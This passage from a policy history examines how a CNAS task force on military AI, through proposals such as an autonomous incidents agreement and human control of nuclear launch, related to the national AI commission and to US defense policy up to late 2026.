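Finally, the other side might not know why an incident happened. If a drone fires on a patrol boat, the drone's government may have ordered the attack, the drone may have malfunctioned, or it may have followed its instructions correctly in a situation nobody expected. A government that guesses wrong could retaliate for an accident or overlook a deliberate attack. Human crews create the same uncertainty, as the report acknowledged, but a government can at least ask a captain what happened.

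### Confidence-building measures

Horowitz and Scharre proposed confidence-building measures, which are steps such as notification, transparency or a hotline that states take to lower the risk of unintended war. Their main model was the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 after five years of negotiation. American and Soviet ships often encountered each other at sea, and the agreement restricted dangerous maneuvers and harassment, set up ways to announce naval movements, and provided for regular meetings. It did not require either country to give up ships. Confidence-building measures differ in this way from arms control, in which states agree to forgo certain weapons or uses of them.

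The record of such measures is mixed. In 1998 and 2014 the United States and China signed agreements on encounters at sea and in the air, but incidents continued. Border agreements between India and China did not prevent the clashes of 2020, though they probably reduced deaths, since both sides mostly avoided using firearms. In cyberspace the major powers had no clear shared interest, and their talks achieved little. Horowitz and Scharre presented their own proposals as ideas for further study and discussed the drawbacks of each.

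**Shared testing standards** would address the race to the bottom. Governments could publish how they test military AI without revealing what it can do, much as the United States promotes legal reviews of new weapons without releasing the reviews. They could also agree on common standards or share civilian safety research. The main drawback is that these measures, if they worked, would make an enemy's weapons more reliable. A government would have to decide whether it feared an enemy's working AI more than a faulty one. Danzig's proposal to help opponents control their technology has the same problem.

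**An autonomous incidents agreement** would extend the approach of the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement to drones, with rules for how they behave near foreign forces and perhaps a hotline for incidents. Because outsiders cannot inspect a drone's software, they would judge compliance by behavior they can see, such as whether it keeps its distance. A state may still decide that it benefits from breaking the rules.

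**Marking** would tell other forces how autonomous a vehicle is, through paint, lights or radio signals. A state could use false markings. Even markings made in good faith might mislead, because many systems switch between modes and their own operators sometimes misunderstand them.

**Off-limits areas** would keep autonomous systems out of places such as demilitarized zones and airliner routes. However, the places where an incident is most likely to escalate are often disputed, and a government that withdraws its drones from them may seem to be weakening its claim to them.

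**Human control of nuclear launch** would rule out any system that could fire nuclear weapons automatically. The Soviet Union built a partly automated system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand," to ensure retaliation if an attack killed its leaders. A country that fears such an attack may want a similar system, and might be quicker to launch on a false alarm if it didn't have one. Horowitz and Scharre thought cheating would matter little, because most states would sign only if they already intended to keep people in control. They quoted Shanahan, then head of the JAIC, who strongly favored military AI but said of nuclear command and control that "there is one area where I pause." They also suggested banning nuclear weapons on uncrewed submarines and aircraft. No country was known to deploy such weapons, but Russia was reportedly developing a nuclear-armed underwater drone, which a ban would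 have to address.

### An example with two drones

Horowitz and Scharre also suggested a rule that a country could adopt alone, under which its drones would never fire first but would fire back if attacked. If every country adopted it, the result might be stable.

Suppose two countries each keep an armed drone boat in a disputed strait, and both have announced this rule. As an illustration, say a country gains 2 points by sinking the other boat and loses 5 by taking return fire. If a boat under attack can fire back 60 percent of the time, shooting first gains 2 points but loses 3 on average, a net loss of 1, so both countries do better by holding their fire.

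Suppose one country gets a better missile, so that its target can fire back only 10 percent of the time. The average loss from shooting first falls to half a point, leaving a net gain of 1.5 points. The other country can do the same calculation and may decide to shoot before it loses its boat. With these numbers, the rule holds only if the chance of return fire is above 40 percent. The rule is safer if ships or aircraft elsewhere would also respond, since the first shot cannot destroy them.

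Submarines show how such a rule can break down. The old law on capturing ships in wartime required a submarine to surface before attacking a merchant ship, which exposed the submarine to attack and took away its main advantage. In the First World War, states turned to unrestricted submarine warfare instead.

The rule can also fail when nobody wants to break it. If one boat's sensors mistake a flare for a gunshot, it will fire back at an attack that never happened. The second boat, now actually under attack, will return fire. Both will have followed the rule as well as their sensors allowed. The threat of return fire can deter a government from attacking but can't prevent sensor errors, which is Danzig's point about deterrence.

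### Which limits can last

In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), Scharre and Lamberth examined formal limits on weapons. They thanked Miles Brundage, who had joined the task force the year before, for comments on the draft. This is one of the few records of what an ordinary member contributed.

Scharre and Lamberth argued that arms control succeeds when states want it and can make it work. Whether states want it depends mainly on how useful the weapon is, weighed against how horrible or destabilizing it seems. Making it work requires a clear rule that states are able to follow, a way to check each other's compliance, and preferably a small number of countries whose agreement is essential. The ban on permanently blinding lasers has lasted, but early limits on submarines and on bombing cities from the air failed, partly because armed forces found them impractical in war. Simple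 rules, such as "no gas", do better than complicated ones. They also wrote that in wartime, fear of enemy reprisal restrains armies more than international disapproval does.

They considered a ban on all military AI infeasible, because the technology has so many civilian uses, but thought states might limit particular uses. By their criteria, human control of nuclear launch is the most promising of the 2021 proposals. The rule is fairly simple, only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and most of them probably do not want to automate launch, but compliance would be hard to verify. Rules for drones would be easier to verify, since other countries can watch how a drone behaves, but far more countries own drones, as do armed groups.

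*Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* cites an essay by Horowitz on how failures familiar from civilian AI, such as those caused by poor training data, could also occur in war. It also describes a danger from AI that works well, which better testing would not reduce. Sensors, AI analysis and precise conventional weapons might together allow a country to find and destroy an enemy's mobile nuclear missiles. A country afraid of losing its missiles this way would have more reason to want automatic retaliation, which could make even the nuclear proposal harder to agree on.

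Scharre still considers a total ban on autonomous weapons unrealistic. In an interview summarized by Rodriguez, he argued instead for "circuit breakers," a term for the mechanisms that automatically halt trading on stock exchanges when prices fall too fast. Danzig had similarly wanted designers to build in limits from the start. An automatic halt could stop two systems from escalating before their operators understood what was happening, but a military would have to trust that its enemy's systems would halt too.

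## Links to the national AI commission and effect on US defense policy

CNAS hoped its reports would persuade the government. It is hard to tell whether they did, because many of their recommendations resembled what officials were already planning.

Three kinds of evidence would suggest that the task force influenced policy: an official document cites its work, a member carries an idea from it into a government post, or one of its proposals comes before a policy that nobody in government was already preparing. None of these is conclusive alone, since people cite work that merely agrees with them, officials often held their ideas before they joined a task force, and two groups can reach the same conclusion separately. The case for influence is much stronger when at least two kinds of evidence support it.

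### The national commission

The task force's most direct route to policy was the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a temporary federal commission that Congress created in August 2018 through Section 1051 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2019. According to NSCAI's *Final Report*, its subjects included competitiveness, research, the workforce, ethics and the risks of military use, most of which were also on the task force's agenda. NSCAI had more ways to get results than the task force did, because it reported to the president and Congress and supplied draft laws and executive orders with its recommendations.

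Eric Schmidt chaired the commission and Work was vice chair. SD Québec's *Googlers headline new commission on AI and national security* (2019), a repost of a C4ISRNET article, gives the initial budget as $10 million and lists all 15 commissioners. Moore was one of them, so both of the task force's original co-chairs had seats.

José-Marie Griffiths, the president of Dakota State University, also served on both the commission and the task force. CNAS announced her as a new task force member in August 2021, five months after the commission's final report, so she could have brought the commission's ideas to the task force but not the other way around.

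The field is small, so shared members are weak evidence of influence. Jason Matheny, whose checklist Danzig had reproduced, was also a commissioner. So was the chief executive of In-Q-Tel, where Sewall worked.

The task force and the commission were in contact. When Schmidt and Work issued a public call for ideas, the task force's research director answered it. Horowitz and Kahn (2020) argued in *The AI Literacy Gap Hobbling American Officialdom* that most decisions about AI would fall to officials with no technical training, who might not know what to ask or might trust an algorithm too much. They suggested wargames, university courses, basic coding lessons and at least one aide with AI expertise for each senior leader. They acknowledged that Congress had already told the Pentagon to write an AI education strategy for service members. Their contribution was to extend the idea to civilians.

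In September 2020, Schmidt, Work and Griffiths were among four members of the commission who submitted *Joint Written Testimony* to a House subcommittee. The subcommittee's senior Republican, Elise Stefanik, had introduced the bill for a commission in 2018. Congress put several of the commission's recommendations into the next defense authorization act, before the final report came out in March 2021.

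### What the commission took from CNAS

NSCAI's clearest borrowing is in the fourth chapter of its final report, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*. One of the chapter's 32 endnotes cites Horowitz and Scharre's January 2021 CNAS report on international stability, and two cite Scharre's 2018 book, *Army of None*. The chapter proposes that the United States, Russia and China work toward an "international autonomous incidents agreement" based on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, and it cites the CNAS report in support. Horowitz and Scharre had suggested an agreement with the same name and model two months earlier.

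Scharre and Horowitz had also advised the commission privately as consultants, Scharre said at an event that week, transcribed in CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Role of Confidence-Building Measures* (2021). Horowitz was pleased that the commission had "picked up some of those ideas based on their own research," but said that the commissioners "wrote whatever they wanted at the end of the day." Scharre said he could not take any credit. The commission may therefore have heard the proposal in conversation before CNAS published it. Either way, there is good evidence of influence by these two, but little evidence about the other members of the task force.

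The commission also wanted the United States to declare publicly that only humans could authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same promise from Russia and China. It described the problem as a prisoner's dilemma. A country may prefer that nobody automates nuclear launch, but if it suspects a rival is doing so, it has more reason to build its own automatic system. Promises could ease that suspicion even though nobody could verify them.

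In January, Horowitz and Scharre had proposed human control of nuclear launch, but their claim to originality is weaker here. The commission cited a Pentagon handbook that already said any use of nuclear weapons required the president's explicit authorization. Kerstin Vignard of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research said at the CNAS event that the recommendation confirmed existing policy. The recommendation added a public declaration and a diplomatic effort to get others to follow.

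The commission was more permissive about human control of other weapons than Work had sounded in March 2018. It endorsed human judgment in decisions to kill but considered it "neither realistic nor desirable" to require a person to authorize every step of an attack. Once someone had approved a target or group of targets, a weapon could complete the remaining steps by itself. How often it should stop for further approval would depend on the setting. A weapon that spent a long time in a city might need more frequent authorization than one operating underwater, where there are fewer people and conditions change less.

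This left a person with the final authority to start an attack, as Moore had wanted, but did not keep a human in the loop for each action. The Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* contrasted the commission's confidence with the view of human rights and arms control groups that fully autonomous weapons could not be trusted to obey the laws of war. Helen Toner of CSET said some readers thought the report strongly favored autonomous weapons. Scharre, who knew the existing policy well, saw nothing new in the report's position.

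The link is less certain for testing. The July 2018 competition report had recommended research on AI safety and the use of red teams. NSCAI's *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems* supported both, but went further by calling for "an entirely new type" of testing and evaluation. The commission argued that existing methods could not show whether an AI system would work as intended, especially when it interacted with people and other systems.

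In a January 2021 draft, the commission cited an October 2020 paper by Flournoy and colleagues at her consulting firm, WestExec Advisors, as an earlier proposal for red teams, rather than the CNAS report (NSCAI, 2021). Flournoy had belonged to the task force from the start, so a member's advice reached the commission through her company. The draft cites the paper only as "a similar recommendation," which does not establish where the commission got the idea.

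Both CNAS and the commission wanted to make it easier for foreign AI specialists to stay in the United States, a change that technology companies and universities had sought for years. CNAS had concentrated on visas. The commission's most distinctive proposal was a Digital Service Academy modeled on the five military service academies, according to ITPro's *US "unprepared" to defend against AI threats*. *The American AI Century* had no close equivalent.

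### People who moved between the task force and government

Horowitz is the best example of a task force member who could have brought its ideas into government. He joined the Pentagon in April 2022, according to CSIS's *The State of DOD AI and Autonomy Policy* (2024), eight months after CNAS had listed him as a member. According to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Michael Horowitz Bio* (2026), he directed the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office and then became deputy assistant secretary of defense for force development and emerging capabilities, a new position that combined two offices. He has since returned to the University of Pennsylvania.

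His first office handled the January 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, so he was in a position to shape it. But the Pentagon would have revised the directive without him, because its rules required an update within ten years and the original dated from November 2012. The revision kept the original's central requirement that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." Scharre had helped write the original, so in this case a major idea had moved from the government to CNAS years before the task force existed.

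Horowitz's influence on the political declaration on military AI is more plausible. The State Department announced the declaration in February 2023, and more than 50 countries have endorsed it. They make commitments that are not legally binding, such as testing military AI, training the people who use it and being able to shut down a system that does not work as intended. These commitments resemble the shared testing standards that Horowitz and Scharre had proposed two years earlier, and Horowitz was at the Pentagon when the government prepared the declaration.

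Two kinds of evidence therefore support a link, but the declaration also had other sources. In 2021, NSCAI recommended developing standards with allies, building on the Pentagon's AI principles and on 11 principles that a UN expert group had agreed on in 2019. Horowitz had also advised NSCAI, so its influence cannot be cleanly separated from his.

Lynne Parker, a computer scientist at the University of Tennessee, was on the task force's original membership list. She joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy later in 2018 and was there when President Trump signed an executive order on AI in February 2019. She already had years of experience in federal AI policy, including helping to lead work on the government's 2016 plan for AI research, so her few months on the task force are unlikely to be the source of her views.

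Two members of the research staff also worked on AI at the Pentagon. Gregory Allen, who co-wrote two of the 2018 reports, became head of strategy and policy at the JAIC. Brendan McCord helped plan the JAIC while working for the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military. These positions gave people close to the task force access to decisions, but without a document connecting their CNAS work to a particular decision, they are not evidence that the work influenced policy.

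Shanahan, by contrast, joined the task force only after leaving government. He retired directly from the JAIC in 2020, according to CNAS's *John (Jack) N.T. Shanahan*. Any influence while he was in office would therefore have been his influence on CNAS, whose 2021 report on international stability quoted him.

### Proposals and outcomes

Work's most ambitious proposal was a national AI agency. At the launch in March 2018, he said it could resolve disputes over intellectual property and combine the strengths of defense laboratories and technology companies. But a month later, in CNAS's *Making the Case for an 'Artificial Intelligence Agency'* (2018), he said he was "not certain that an agency is necessary," but that the country needed a national response.

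The government never created the NASA-style agency that Work had in mind. The nearest equivalent, the National AI Initiative Office, opened in the White House in January 2021 with Parker as its first director. Unlike NASA, it coordinated the work of existing agencies.

The table sets other policies beside the closest proposal from people connected with the task force.

| Policy | Related proposal | Other origins |
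|---|---|---|
| JAIC (June 2018) | Work's call for leadership on AI within the Pentagon (March 2018) | Defense Innovation Board's advice to set up an AI center (by 2017) |
| NSCAI (August 2018) | Work's suggestion of a presidential task force or commission (March 2018) | Stefanik's bill (March 2018) |
| Stricter review of foreign investment (August 2018) | CNAS competition report (July 2018) | Bill in Congress (November 2017) |
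| Executive order on AI (February 2019) | National AI strategy, in the same report | White House AI summit (May 2018) |
| Pentagon AI principles (February 2020) | International norms for safe use, in the same report | Defense Innovation Board's draft (October 2019) |
| Revised Directive 3000.09 (January 2023) | No close match | Original directive (2012), due for renewal |
| Political declaration on military AI (February 2023) | Shared testing standards (January 2021) | Pentagon AI principles; NSCAI's proposal for standards with allies |
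| US-China statement on nuclear launch (November 2024) | Human control of nuclear launch (January 2021) | Existing US policy; NSCAI's proposal for matching promises |

The idea behind the JAIC predates the task force. Work told reporters at the launch that the idea of an AI "center of excellence" had come from the Defense Innovation Board, a group of outside advisers to the Pentagon, before he left office (CNAS 2018). The Pentagon ordered the creation of the JAIC on June 27, 2018, only eight days after CNAS published its primer. Work may have helped the idea along earlier, as deputy secretary.

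Work also said at the launch that a national response would need a push from the White House, perhaps through a commission, and a partner in Congress. Stefanik introduced her bill five days later. The launch probably did not prompt the bill, because five days is very little time to draft one and Work had suggested a commission appointed by the president. The July competition report could not have prompted it either, since CNAS wrote there that the bill had already been introduced.

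The same report recommended reforming the committee that reviews foreign investment for security risks. Congress had already been considering such a reform for eight months. It became law on August 13, less than three weeks after the report came out, as part of the defense act that created NSCAI, so CNAS at most added its support to a nearly finished bill.

The timing is a little more consistent with CNAS having influenced the executive order. A CNAS report called for a national AI strategy in July 2018, and the order launched one seven months later. But the report noted that the administration had already held an AI summit, made AI a research priority and announced plans to study how to keep the country's lead. Many companies and researchers were also asking for a strategy, especially after China published its plan.

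The Defense Innovation Board again has a stronger claim than CNAS to have shaped the Pentagon's AI principles. The Board consulted experts and the public, then proposed five principles, which the Pentagon adopted with changes in wording. CNAS had recommended only that the United States develop international norms for the safe use of AI, and it didn't specify those norms in its report.

The statement on nuclear launch is harder to judge. The October 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human in the loop for decisions to use nuclear weapons, and NSCAI had asked for the review to include such a promise. Two years later, President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over these decisions. NSCAI had recommended that the United States make its own declaration first and then seek the same from China.

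Horowitz and Scharre probably contributed to that sequence by advising the commission. Their proposal also came before both statements, and Horowitz was working at the Pentagon when it published the review. But the United States had little reason to oppose a promise that matched its existing policy, and many other experts recommended it. Persuading China was harder and took years of diplomacy by people with no connection to the task force. According to NSCAI, Chinese experts had been hesitant about such a commitment in unofficial talks.

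### US policy in late 2026

The Pentagon now puts more emphasis on speed. Its January 2026 AI strategy, issued by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, calls for an "AI-first" military and treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than fielding imperfect systems. The task force's leaders also wanted faster adoption, and NSCAI had set a 2025 deadline for the basic infrastructure. But the strategy accepts more of the risk that Horowitz and Scharre saw in rushed testing.

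In 2022 the military merged the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) into a larger office for data and AI. An internal memo of November 30, 2026 sets out plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite the military's drone efforts by October 2027, according to DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (December 2026).

Brittleness, a weakness of AI systems that the 2018 primer had described, remains a concern. In *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed that military AI systems be certified before the Pentagon awards a contract. Suppliers would have to document their tests, training data, known failures and suitable uses. ARI argued that brittleness was a design problem that operators could do little about once a system was in use, and it evidently thought existing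 safeguards were not enough.

The promise of human control over nuclear launch does not settle how far AI may shape the information leaders receive. NSCAI had accepted the use of AI for early warning, where it might help eliminate false alarms. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) is studying AI in nuclear command, and Shanahan sits on the project's executive committee. The project's final recommendations are due by late 2026, according to IST's *Meet the Executive Committee Members, Working Group Co-Chairs, and Working Group Experts* (2026).

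International rules on autonomous weapons have gone further than NSCAI wanted. In 2021 it opposed a global ban, arguing that countries had not agreed on a definition of such weapons, that inspectors would need access to secret software to check compliance, and that Russia and China would probably violate a ban that the United States and its allies obeyed.

On November 21, 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to write a text (*U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, The Science Diplomat, November 2026). The governments did not decide whether the rules would be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. The US position is thus still close to the one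 NSCAI supported under Schmidt and Work, a policy they had inherited.
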